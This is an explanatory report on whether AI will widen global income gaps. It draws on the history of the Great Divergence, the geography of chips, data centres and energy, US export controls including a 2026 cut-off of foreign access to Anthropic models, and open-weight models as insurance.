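Some AI tools have produced impressive results. In Ghana, pupils gained nearly an extra year of learning after using Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. This cost about $5 per pupil. Nuru, a phone app that can work offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural extension officers. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and saved others as much as $560. In a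 randomised trial across 40 health facilities in Kenya, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often.

The evidence in medicine is thinner than these examples suggest. The Kenyan trial reported gains in knowledge and visits, which do not necessarily mean better health. The World Bank also cites Cough Against TB, an Indian tool that analyzes the sound of coughs and correctly flagged nine people in ten, but that figure comes from its developer's website. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Some tools also work poorly in new settings. One that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from the lighting in its training images.

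Small AI can also widen gaps between its users. A WhatsApp assistant for small businesses in Kenya helped only the owners who were already doing well, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. The supply of free models may also shrink, as the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

An AI tutor that costs five dollars is still very valuable to a poor country. Tools like this could noticeably improve life in a bypassed region, though probably more slowly than in a transformed one.

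### Do today's gaps predict later ones?

Gaps in chatbot use are probably a poor guide to gaps after transformative AI. Use can spread within a few years, as it has in South Korea. Counting users will also matter less once AI does whole jobs by itself, because a company with three employees and ten thousand AI agents would add at most three users to Microsoft's count.

The AI use that most resembles transformative AI is already hard to map. Businesses can connect their own software directly to Claude, with nobody typing into a chat window. Appel and colleagues classed 77 percent of this business use as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude's website. Their country figures cover only the website, so they don't show where the more automated business use takes place.

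Exposure scores will become outdated even faster, because they are based on what AI can do now. If robots become able to plant and harvest cheaply, Burundi could become as exposed as Luxembourg. The scores would not show whether its farmers would gain or lose from that.

The causes of today's gaps are a better guide to the future, because they change slowly. In 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity, and 89 percent of ten-year-olds in the region could not read and understand a simple text. Countries with these problems will struggle to use any new technology, however cheap it becomes. Many middle-income countries don't face these obstacles and could match rich countries in everyday AI use by the early 2030s.

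Ownership of AI has spread far less than its use. Asia and the Pacific has 55 percent of the world's people and, according to UNDP, more than half of its AI users, so use there is not far behind the rest of the world. But China alone holds nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patents, and most of the leading listed AI companies are American or Chinese. If AI comes to do most of the work, a large part of the income may go to the systems' owners, and a country where everyone uses AI could still receive very little of that income.

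## What does the Great Divergence of industrialisation show?

In 1800 most people everywhere were poor. Over the next two centuries a few countries became many times richer than the rest, and much of that gap remains. This Great Divergence is the closest precedent for a patchwork world, because a transformative technology reached some regions generations before others. The evidence consists of income estimates, which are rougher for earlier years, and arguments about causes that nobody can test by experiment.

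### How far incomes diverged

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses Angus Maddison's estimates of historical national incomes to compare 17 "Western" countries (western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan) with the rest of the world. Average income in the West was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Western incomes typically grew by 1.61 percent a year and other incomes by 0.86 percent. Over 180 years, that difference almost quadrupled the ratio of Western to other incomes. Incomes outside the West still rose nearly fivefold, so most countries fell behind without becoming poorer.

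The extremes moved further apart. Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, put the ratio between the richest and poorest countries' incomes at 8.7 in 1870, 38 in 1960 and 45 in 1990. Nobody recorded the poorest countries' incomes in 1870, so Pritchett worked out how low they could have been and settled on $250 per person a year, in 1985 prices adjusted for the cost of living. At that income, people would have eaten about 1,600 calories a day, a level that modern countries have seen almost only in famine or war, and so many small children would have died that the population would have shrunk. (American income in 1870 was $2,063, so the first ratio should really be 8.3, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

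It is hard to deny that incomes diverged, because people need a minimum income to survive. Chad was the poorest country in 1990, at $399 per person. If it had grown as fast as the United States since 1870, its income in 1870 would have been about $46 per person, which is too little to live on.

Rich countries, meanwhile, converged with one another. Japan was the poorest of the 17 in 1870 and grew the fastest. But a list of countries that are rich today makes convergence look more common than it was, because it leaves out Argentina, which was once rich but later fell behind.

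Historians disagree about how large the income gap between regions was when industrialisation began. UNDP, in an article from January 2026, describes "almost no income gap" in 1800, which was also the view of the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Maddison's figures suggest otherwise, with the Netherlands in 1700 already almost three times as rich as India in 1820. Part of the dispute is about which places to compare. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), compared England with the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, and found similar living standards until late in the eighteenth century. Comparing all of China with all of Britain gives a larger gap.

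The dispute matters for AI because, if incomes were nearly equal in 1800, a head start in one group of technologies was enough to divide the world into rich and poor countries. If incomes were already unequal, industry widened a gap that had older causes. AI is arriving in a world that is already unequal, with incomes in Singapore nearly two hundred times those in Afghanistan, according to UNDP.

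### Why industry began where it did

Pomeranz attributes the divergence to coal and colonies. Britain had coal close to its workshops, and the Americas supplied cotton, sugar and timber that would otherwise have taken up scarce British land. He estimates that replacing American cotton with British wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres, more than all of Britain's crop and pasture land. If AI follows this pattern, it will favour places that happen to have cheap power or chip factories, or that can make other places supply what they lack.

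Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), emphasises prices. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that burned fuel to save labour paid for themselves there before they did elsewhere. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for making yarn, earned a return of almost 40 percent a year in England, almost nothing in France, and a negative return in India. Indian employers had no reason to buy one, even if they understood it well. The historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since argued that English hand spinners, mostly women and children, earned too little to fit this explanation.

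Allen's logic applies quite directly to AI. Suppose an AI agent costs $5 an hour to run. A company in Ohio would save money by replacing a clerk who earns $30 an hour, but a company in Dhaka would lose money by replacing one who earns $2 an hour. Poor countries would then adopt AI late even if they had perfect access to it. That would protect their clerks for a while but also delay any growth in output per worker.

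Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson trace the gap to institutions, the rules on who may own property, start a business or hold power. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001) tests this by comparing former colonies with different death rates among European settlers. Settlers stayed where disease killed few of them and built institutions that protected property, at least their own, but where it killed many, colonisers built states to extract wealth, and those institutions often outlived colonial rule. The paper found that countries where more settlers had died are much poorer today, and argued that institutions are the reason. Critics replied that the old mortality figures are unreliable and that disease can keep a country poor by itself.

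On this view, cheap AI would do little for a country whose rulers can seize any business that profits from it. *Equality and Development* (2025), a World Inequality Lab paper, instead credits public spending, labour rights, progressive taxes and democracy with making today's rich countries both more equal and more prosperous. It also suggests that extreme inequality held back parts of Latin America, Asia and Africa. If that is right, a country where a small elite collects the income from AI may also grow more slowly.

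Other historians see force as central to the divergence. Walter Rodney argued in *How Europe Underdeveloped Africa* (1972) that slavery and colonial rule enriched Europe by draining Africa. Sven Beckert's *Empire of Cotton* (2014) connects British mills to enslaved workers in America and to armed trade in Asia. These accounts imply that a region leading in AI may deliberately hold others back by taking their resources or closing its markets to them.

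Comin and Mestieri raise a problem for explanations based on trade alone. World trade collapsed with the First World War and did not regain its earlier level until the 1970s, yet incomes kept diverging throughout. This is a weaker objection to explanations based on conquest, since European empires lasted until well after 1945.

These explanations overlap, and Pomeranz's colonies were themselves conquests. It would be a mistake to pick one and read AI's future from it.

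### India's spinners and weavers

A new technology can harm people who never use it, as happened in India during industrialisation. In the early eighteenth century India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth, and Britain banned most Indian prints to protect its own producers. British machines then made yarn so cheaply that it undersold Indian yarn even in India. By then Britain ruled much of the country, and it taxed Indian cloth heavily in Britain while British cloth entered India at low duties.

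Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to under 2 percent in 1900. Most of that fall came from growth elsewhere, so it overstates the damage. The share of people who lived from industry is a better measure. The economist Amiya Bagchi estimated that in part of Bihar, in the north-east, this share fell from about 19 percent around 1810 to under 9 percent in 1901, though the survey behind the earlier figure is disputed.

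Machines were only one cause of India's industrial decline. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson, in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008), blame much of the early decline on the break-up of the Mughal Empire, which hurt farming, raised grain prices and so pushed up the wages that weavers needed. Imports also let Indian families buy cheaper cloth, and many hand weavers survived by switching to machine-made yarn, but hand spinners had no similar way to adapt.

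India as a whole was closer to being bypassed than harmed. According to Pritchett, who used Maddison's data, Indian income per person grew by 0.31 percent a year between 1870 and 1960, about a fifth of the rate in rich countries. But a spinning district in Bihar was harmed. A city that depends on exporting office work could be harmed in a similar way if foreign AI does the same work for less.

### Faster arrival, shallower use

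Incomes continued to diverge over these two centuries even though technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner. Comin and Mestieri explain this by distinguishing when a technology arrives from how much people use it.

Comin and Mestieri compared how the use of 25 technologies, from spindles to the internet, changed over time in up to 139 countries. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, which let them estimate from each one the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in that country. If the curve levels off lower than in the West, even after accounting for the country's income, people there use the technology less intensively. For example, a country with one telephone exchange in the capital has adopted the telephone but benefits little from it.

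The lag averaged 42 years, but it shrank from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet, and fell faster outside the West than within it. Over the same period, the gap in intensity grew. The table gives the values that the trend lines imply for technologies invented in 1820 and 1983.

| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adoption lag in the West | 37 years | 11 years |
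| Typical adoption lag elsewhere | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use outside the West, compared with the West | 55% | 24% |

Individual technologies scatter widely around the intensity trend, so the last row is only a rough guide.

Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth. In the model, the income gap between the West and the rest of the world widens by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap widened by a factor of 3.9, so they attribute about 75 percent of the divergence to technology adoption. Their estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 80 percent.

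Lags and intensity each account for about half of the divergence that the model produces in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags brought incomes closer together, but the gap in intensity pushed them apart. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

The 75 percent is an accounting result and doesn't explain why people in poorer countries used technologies less. Comin and Mestieri admit that the obvious explanations don't fit well. Geography has hardly changed, and by their reading the quality of institutions has converged, which makes it hard to explain the later divergence by institutions. In slides from 2014, they suggested a vicious circle. People learn to use technology productively by using it, so countries that industrialised early built up know-how that made the next technology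 more useful to them.

The intensity gap also appears in newer data. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, repeats the exercise with 31 technologies, including more digital ones and renewable energy. It finds that the average lag is 41 years and that intensity in developing economies is about half that in advanced ones.

AI could follow the same pattern if chatbots reach every country but companies in the poorer ones never reorganise around them.

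### Does inequality rise and then fall?

In *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, the economist Robert Lucas (2000) expected the divergence to reverse on its own. He simulated a world in which every country starts out equally poor. One country industrialises first and grows by 2 percent a year. The others start later, at random times, and become more likely to start as the world gets richer. Once a country has started, it grows faster the further it is behind the leader, because it can copy what the leader had to invent. With Lucas's settings, a country with a tenth of the leader's income grows by about 8 percent a year.

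World inequality must therefore rise and then fall. It is zero when nobody has industrialised, grows as the first countries pull away from the stagnant ones, and shrinks once most countries have started and are catching up. Lucas thought the peak had already passed and that the gaps would mostly close during the twenty-first century.

Pritchett wrote three years earlier, when the data showed little sign of this. Between 1960 and 1990, 11 of 108 developing countries grew by more than 4.2 percent a year, but 16 shrank. Pritchett accepted that backward countries can grow fast by copying, but pointed out that very few had gained much on the leader.

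Evidence since then has been more favourable to Lucas's view. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) found that poorer countries have grown faster than richer ones on average since the mid-1990s, even without adjusting for differences in schools, policies or anything else. American income per person was 17 times India's in 1950, almost 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017. The share of low-income countries where income per person shrank also fell, from 42 percent in the 1980s to 16 percent in the 2010s.

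But catch-up has been very slow. At the pace since 2000, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half of the gap to the income it is heading for. By the same estimate, a country with a tenth of another's income grows less than one percentage point a year faster, whereas in Lucas's model a successful follower grows about six points faster. Some of this difference is expected, because the estimate also covers countries that have barely begun to industrialise. Middle-income countries have grown fastest, and sub-Saharan Africa has lowered the average.

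*Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2022) also finds convergence since 2000, although economists still argue about how much the underlying pattern has changed. In a summary of their results, Kremer and colleagues attribute the convergence both to faster growth in poorer countries and to slower growth at the frontier. Patel and colleagues give more weight to the poorer countries' improvement. The distinction matters because AI could reverse the slowdown at the frontier, and poor countries might then start to fall behind again even if they kept growing as well as they do now.

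Convergence between countries also does not guarantee that poor people gain. *Growing Pains?*, a comment on Kremer and colleagues' paper, points out that inequality within countries rose during the same period, so the convergence is less good for the world's poor than it first appears.

### How two official bodies use the analogy

The White House's economists and UNDP both compared AI with the Great Divergence in January 2026, for nearly opposite purposes.

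The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) considers whether AI will bring a second divergence if it proves as transformative as industrialisation was, but does not quite reach an answer. It compares countries on investment, performance and use, finds that the United States leads on most measures, and then sets out how the Trump administration plans to secure "American AI dominance". It uses the analogy as a reason to be among the countries that pull ahead. It says little about what would happen to the others, except that they might skip a stage of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without building landline networks.

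UNDP uses the same history to warn countries that might be left behind. It expects AI's benefits to concentrate in well-prepared places while the disruption falls on people least able to cope. It proposes teaching basic digital skills, sharing computing power and models among neighbouring countries, and fitting plans to what each country can sustain. It cites One Laptop per Child, a programme that handed out computers without enough trained teachers or suitable lessons, so many of them went unused. These unused laptops are an example of Comin and Mestieri's intensity gap.

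Both uses of the analogy have weak points. UNDP's claim of near-equality in 1800 is disputed, and it may overstate the technology's role. The Council considers only AI that can do some human tasks but not all, so its comparison doesn't cover AGI. The forecasts it collects for such AI range from a 1 to a 45 percent increase in output, mostly over about ten years. An increase at the low end would be very small compared with that of the Industrial Revolution.

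### Where AI differs from steam

AI spreads faster than steam did, but the leading country may also grow faster, in which case the same delay would leave followers further behind. If a country follows the leader's path *d* years behind, and the leader grows at a rate *g*, the leader is richer by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*d*. An 80-year delay at 2 percent growth gives a ratio of 4.9. At 30 percent growth, a six-year delay gives almost the same ratio. Diffusion would therefore have to be about thirteen times faster to keep the gap caused by delay from widening.

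Rapidly falling prices also weaken the barrier that Allen described. The Council of Economic Advisers cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls at least ninefold a year. At that rate, the $5 agent would cost about 55 cents after a year, and the company in Dhaka would have a reason to buy it. Steam engines, by contrast, took many decades to become efficient enough to be profitable where coal was expensive.

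Delivering AI over networks removes other obstacles. Until the 1840s Britain restricted exports of textile machinery, and a foreign mill owner also needed mechanics who could keep the machines running. Someone with a phone can use an AI model built on another continent and ask the model how to use it. If a lack of know-how held back poor countries' use of earlier technologies, AI could supply some of that know-how and break the vicious circle.

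The record of earlier networks is less encouraging. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the internet reached the average country only six years after its invention, but that people there used it 47 percent as intensively as in the West. Their data were collected before cheap smartphones spread, so the gap may have narrowed. Remote delivery also creates a dependence that steam did not, because access can be cut off from abroad. Nobody in Manchester could switch off a mill in Bombay, but the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

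Ownership is a related difference. Indian merchants opened their own cotton mills in Bombay in the 1850s with imported machines and kept the profits, whereas a company that rents AI pays the AI's owner for every task. The Council reports that private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in second-placed China. Concentrated ownership need not mean high prices, and the fall in AI prices suggests competition has so far passed much of the benefit to users. The danger is greater if one developer gets far enough ahead to charge what it likes.

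The largest break with the past would be a falling need for human labour. Japan, South Korea and China caught up largely by combining foreign technology with cheap workers and selling the products to richer countries. Lucas's model doesn't specify how latecomers copy the leader, but it depends on some route like this. If AI and robots can run a factory for less than the lowest wages, cheap workers are no longer a reason to build it in a poor country. The Council replies that machines have always created new work. Agriculture employed 43 percent of American workers in 1860 and 1.2 percent in 2015, and most Americans now work in kinds of jobs that have appeared since 1940. But the Council accepts that AI could be an exception if it becomes able to work as independently as people do. A poor country would then need land, energy, capital or a share in the machines to catch up.

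## Does the location of chips, data centres and energy decide who gains?

A few companies make AI chips, and most of the chips are in the United States, in data centres that can each use as much electricity as a small city. Whether people elsewhere miss out depends on how well they can share in AI's gains from a distance. Sales estimates, customs records and satellite images show roughly where the chips are. Evidence on who profits comes mainly from two economic models, which cover today's data-centre industry but not transformative AI.

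### From chip design to the power plant

An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Factories make the logic die by using lithography machines to print billions of transistors onto silicon. According to TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

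| Step | Where the leaders are | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, Google, AMD) | US government |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | Dutch and US governments |
| Fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | Taiwanese and US governments, or China by blockade |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (Samsung, SK Hynix) | South Korean and US governments |
| Processing of critical minerals | China | Chinese government |
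| Data centres | United States | Regulators and grid operators where they stand |
| Electricity | China generates the most | Grid operators and fuel suppliers |

No country controls every step of the AI supply chain. The United States comes closest, because it designs the chips and its allies supply most of the equipment. China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports, and it also makes many critical parts for the large transformers that connect data centres to the grid. North American buyers already wait more than two years on average for such a transformer (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

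US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, depends on a Chinese factory that fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Memory is an even tighter limit. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, that figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028.

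China has no comparable shortage of electricity. It generates nearly two and a half times as much as the United States and, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

### Who has the compute

The most widely quoted estimate, from spring 2025, puts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) repeats it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records and data on Chinese production. It puts 72 percent of all AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself) and about 18 percent in all other countries together. The two estimates use different methods,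 so the lower figures don't show that either country's share has fallen.

These shares are by territory. Measured by ownership, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. This is close to the American share by territory only by coincidence, since the five companies also own data centres abroad and other firms own some in the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent by Epoch AI's count, which excludes smuggled chips. Smuggling may be substantial, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute.

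The chip supplier is the third thing to check, after territory and ownership. If Microsoft built a data centre in Kenya, it would be on Kenyan territory but American-owned, with American-designed chips. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, may rely on foreign chip parts, although its location, owner and chip supplier all appear to be Chinese. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site uses Ascend 910C chips, and a teardown of one such chip found logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea.

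Horinger is also a good measure of how far behind China is in hardware. Land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running 20 months later, a respectable pace. By August 2026 the site had cost $6.4 billion and had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028. The capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months and at that rate would grow about sixfold in the same period. Other Chinese sites will add to the country's total. TechNode (2026) reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips, equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s, elsewhere in Inner Mongolia.

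Most countries host no public cloud sites that rent out AI chips. In 2024, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins surveyed which public cloud regions (sites where a provider rents out computing) offered GPUs, the main type of AI chip. They sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training, the process of building a model. The "Compute South" has chips suited only to inference, or running a finished model for its users. The "Compute Desert" has no GPUs for rent. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the survey found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and only 30 of those countries had regions with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52.

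The survey counted regions rather than chips, so a small site in Chile would count as much as a huge one in Virginia. It also left out private data centres. Its categories are still useful, because a country in the Compute South can run AI for its own hospitals but has to get the model from elsewhere.

None of these positions is fixed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, roughly 60 percent of all AI compute is less than a year old, and a country that started buying on a large scale could gain a noticeable share within a few years, if it could afford the chips and suppliers were willing to sell to it.

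### Why cheap electricity is not enough

An energy-rich developing country might hope to sell computing instead of gas or hydropower. The World Bank economist Michael Lokshin, in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), tested this idea with a trade model that covers 85 countries. In it, the cost of producing compute depends on a country's electricity, hardware and data-centre costs, and each country has limited capacity. Two further costs come between producer and buyer. One is for delay, which matters for inference because a user is waiting, but not for training. The other is a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost of relying on a country that the buyer doesn't fully trust. In simplified form:

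delivered price = production cost × (1 + cost of delay) × (1 + trust premium)

Production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries because hardware makes up about 90 percent of the cost, and chips cost much the same everywhere. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but once Lokshin adds the trust premium, they lose nearly all their potential exports to rich buyers.

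An invented example with similar proportions shows how this happens. Suppose an hour on one AI chip costs $2.10 to produce in a rich country with expensive power, and an energy-rich exporter saves 25 cents of that on electricity and buildings. But the exporter's local firms also pay more to borrow. Lokshin calculates that an interest gap of 10 percentage points adds about 29 cents an hour, which is more than the saving.

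| Cost of one chip-hour | Rich buyer's own country | Energy-rich exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Power, cooling and buildings | $0.30 | $0.05 |
| Dearer finance | none | $0.29 |
| Trust premium of 10% | none | $0.21 |
| Price to the buyer | $2.10 | $2.35 |

The exporter starts out 12 percent cheaper and ends up 12 percent dearer. Even free electricity would save it only a few more cents.

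An American cloud company could build in the same country with cheap American finance, and its customers might trust it wherever its machines were. It would then sell at $1.85 and win the business. But only 5 cents of that price would pay for local power and buildings, and the profit would go abroad. Foreign ownership is therefore the easiest way for a poor country to host data centres, but it also earns the country the least.

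Actual investment fits the model reasonably well. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest potential producer of the 85, has 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most among developing countries, although their costs are mid-range. Armenia may become an exception, with a $4 billion project to install 50,000 GPUs.

The precise results deserve less confidence, because nobody can measure trust the way they measure electricity prices. Even the index of each country's grid reliability is partly a judgement, since it combines governance ratings with grid scores that the author assigned, according to Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026). The main result deserves more confidence because it follows almost directly from the high and uniform price of chips.

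### The Gulf as a test case

People who expect energy-rich states to win usually point to the Persian Gulf, where governments hope to export AI as they do oil. Their best argument depends much more on how soon power is available than on its price per kilowatt-hour, because a company with chips on order will pay a great deal to switch them on a year earlier.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over its twelve-year life. Doubling the price of electricity would cost its owner $441 million, but a one-year delay would cost about $550 million. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. This speed puts the UAE first in the ranking, 3.5 percent ahead of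 the United States. Its officials can order state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, whereas an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners.

The ranking leaves out the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. If the war delays projects by six months and raises building and insurance costs, the UAE loses its two-month head start and falls 1.7 percent behind the United States. A longer war with a one-year delay would put it sixth, 7.8 percent behind.

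The Gulf also generates too little electricity to host most of the world's AI. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to draw more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. Over a full year, that would come to about 876 terawatt-hours, more than the roughly 800 that all the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build the data centres together, so they have a reason to stress the Gulf's risks. But in both their Carnegie model and Lokshin's model, cheap electricity is a minor advantage. Speed matters more in the Carnegie model and trust matters more in Lokshin's, probably because the researchers were studying different problems. Most of the ten countries in the Carnegie model are rich democracies that Western buyers already trust, whereas Lokshin asks why developing countries with low costs fail to sell to those buyers.

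The Gulf states have energy, quick permits and a great deal of money, but they still need foreign chips. China has far more electricity but cannot get enough chips. So energy can help a region host data centres only if the countries that control the chip supply chain allow it. That could change if chips become plentiful and power becomes the main shortage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes early signs of such a shift.

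### Renting compute from abroad

Most users don't need to know where the chips are, because delay is unimportant for most of today's AI uses. A company in Nairobi can rent computing in Virginia over the internet. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Singapore is short of land and power, so data centres just across the border can do some of its computing. Singaporeans are still among the world's heaviest users of Claude. Even Chinese companies could generally rent chips in foreign data centres under the US rules that Epoch AI described in April 2026.

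Bianchini and colleagues found that countries with more supercomputing capacity publish more breakthrough papers that combine AI with supercomputers. Local machines might help scientists produce these papers, but countries with strong universities also tend to buy supercomputers, so the correlation doesn't show that they do.

The drawback of renting is that someone else can end the arrangement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a country cannot stockpile AI capabilities as it can oil. A supplier might cut the country off because of sanctions, a corporate decision or a shortage in the supplier's own country. Distance will also matter more for robots and self-driving cars, which sometimes need a response faster than a data centre on another continent can send one.

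### Export controls and the June 2026 order

Until 2026, US export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips and the equipment to make them. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended these controls with its AI diffusion rule, which capped chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Just Security reports that the administration thought the rule would stifle innovation.

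Controls on China remained, and in September 2026 Epoch AI was still describing limits on the lithography machines and memory that Huawei most needs. Nvidia's chief executive says the company's share of China's AI chip market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware, while Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that US sales of three million H200s, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

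It is less clear how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but according to Ahmed its best models are at most about nine months behind. The commercial gap is much larger. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A chip shortage may be one reason, because serving each customer takes compute. Chinese firms also charge less.

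In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to AI models for the first time, according to Lawfare. On June 2, the White House had issued an order creating a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality, so the directive led to a worldwide shutdown that also cut off Americans (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations points out that some of the employees who built and maintained the models were foreign nationals.

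About two weeks after the order, the Commerce Secretary let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again, Tech Policy Press reports. Both models were back on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The cause of the ban is still disputed. Some people blame Anthropic for sharing Mythos with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, while others see the ban as part of a longer quarrel between the company and the administration.

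By October the government had not published its review framework. Conner writes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, or whether a company subject to it may share a model with a foreign government. The Center for American Progress regards it as a de facto licensing system. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that foreigners may conclude that they shouldn't rely on American AI for their future.

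Local data centres would not have protected anyone from this order. A Norwegian company with its own Nvidia chips in Oslo would have lost access to Fable on the same day as everyone else, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. The US government could cut off access because it had authority over the developer. A country that wants protection from such a cut-off needs a model that nobody can withdraw.

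### Open-weight models as a way round

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that make it up. If a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that the developer then loses control of the model. No government can recall copies already downloaded, so an open-weight model is the best protection available to a country that fears being cut off.

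A downloaded model is only partial insurance. It falls behind unless someone keeps releasing better ones, and the open share of notable new models is shrinking. Running it also takes chips, so a country in the Compute Desert would have to rent machines abroad and would then depend on a cloud company instead of a model developer. This dependence is milder because the country could move the same model to another provider, but sanctions could close off many providers at once.

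*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes to make the wide release of weights safer by building safeguards into chips that would let someone check how people use the chips. This might persuade governments to tolerate open models, but it would also give whoever controls the safeguards another way to cut off people's access.

A government could instead train its own model. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, by 2026 less than ten million dollars was enough to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. But the hardware and energy cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and forecasts for late 2027 range from one to three billion dollars per model. Few states can afford that, though a determined one can still build an older model.

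Last year's model is enough for translating documents, tutoring children or reading X-rays. It would be a poor substitute for the newest systems if they were designing weapons or speeding up research in ways that older ones could not. Open models therefore limit how far a bypassed region falls behind in everyday services, but do much less to close a gap in military and technological power.

### Hosting, owning and using

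A region that hosts data centres gets construction work, some permanent jobs and tax revenue. Its government also gains legal authority over the machines, so it can inspect them, insist on local partners and keep military or medical data inside the country. But governments often bargain these gains away. India, for example, offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could save the owner of one 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars and would cost India much of the revenue it might have expected as host.

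Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that hosts could gain influence like that of OPEC's oil producers, because even a small share of the world's compute would be missed if it went offline. The comparison overstates most hosts' influence. Oil stays in the ground until its owner sells it, but AI chips need replacing every three to six years, and a host that shut down a foreign company's data centre might find nobody willing to sell it new ones.

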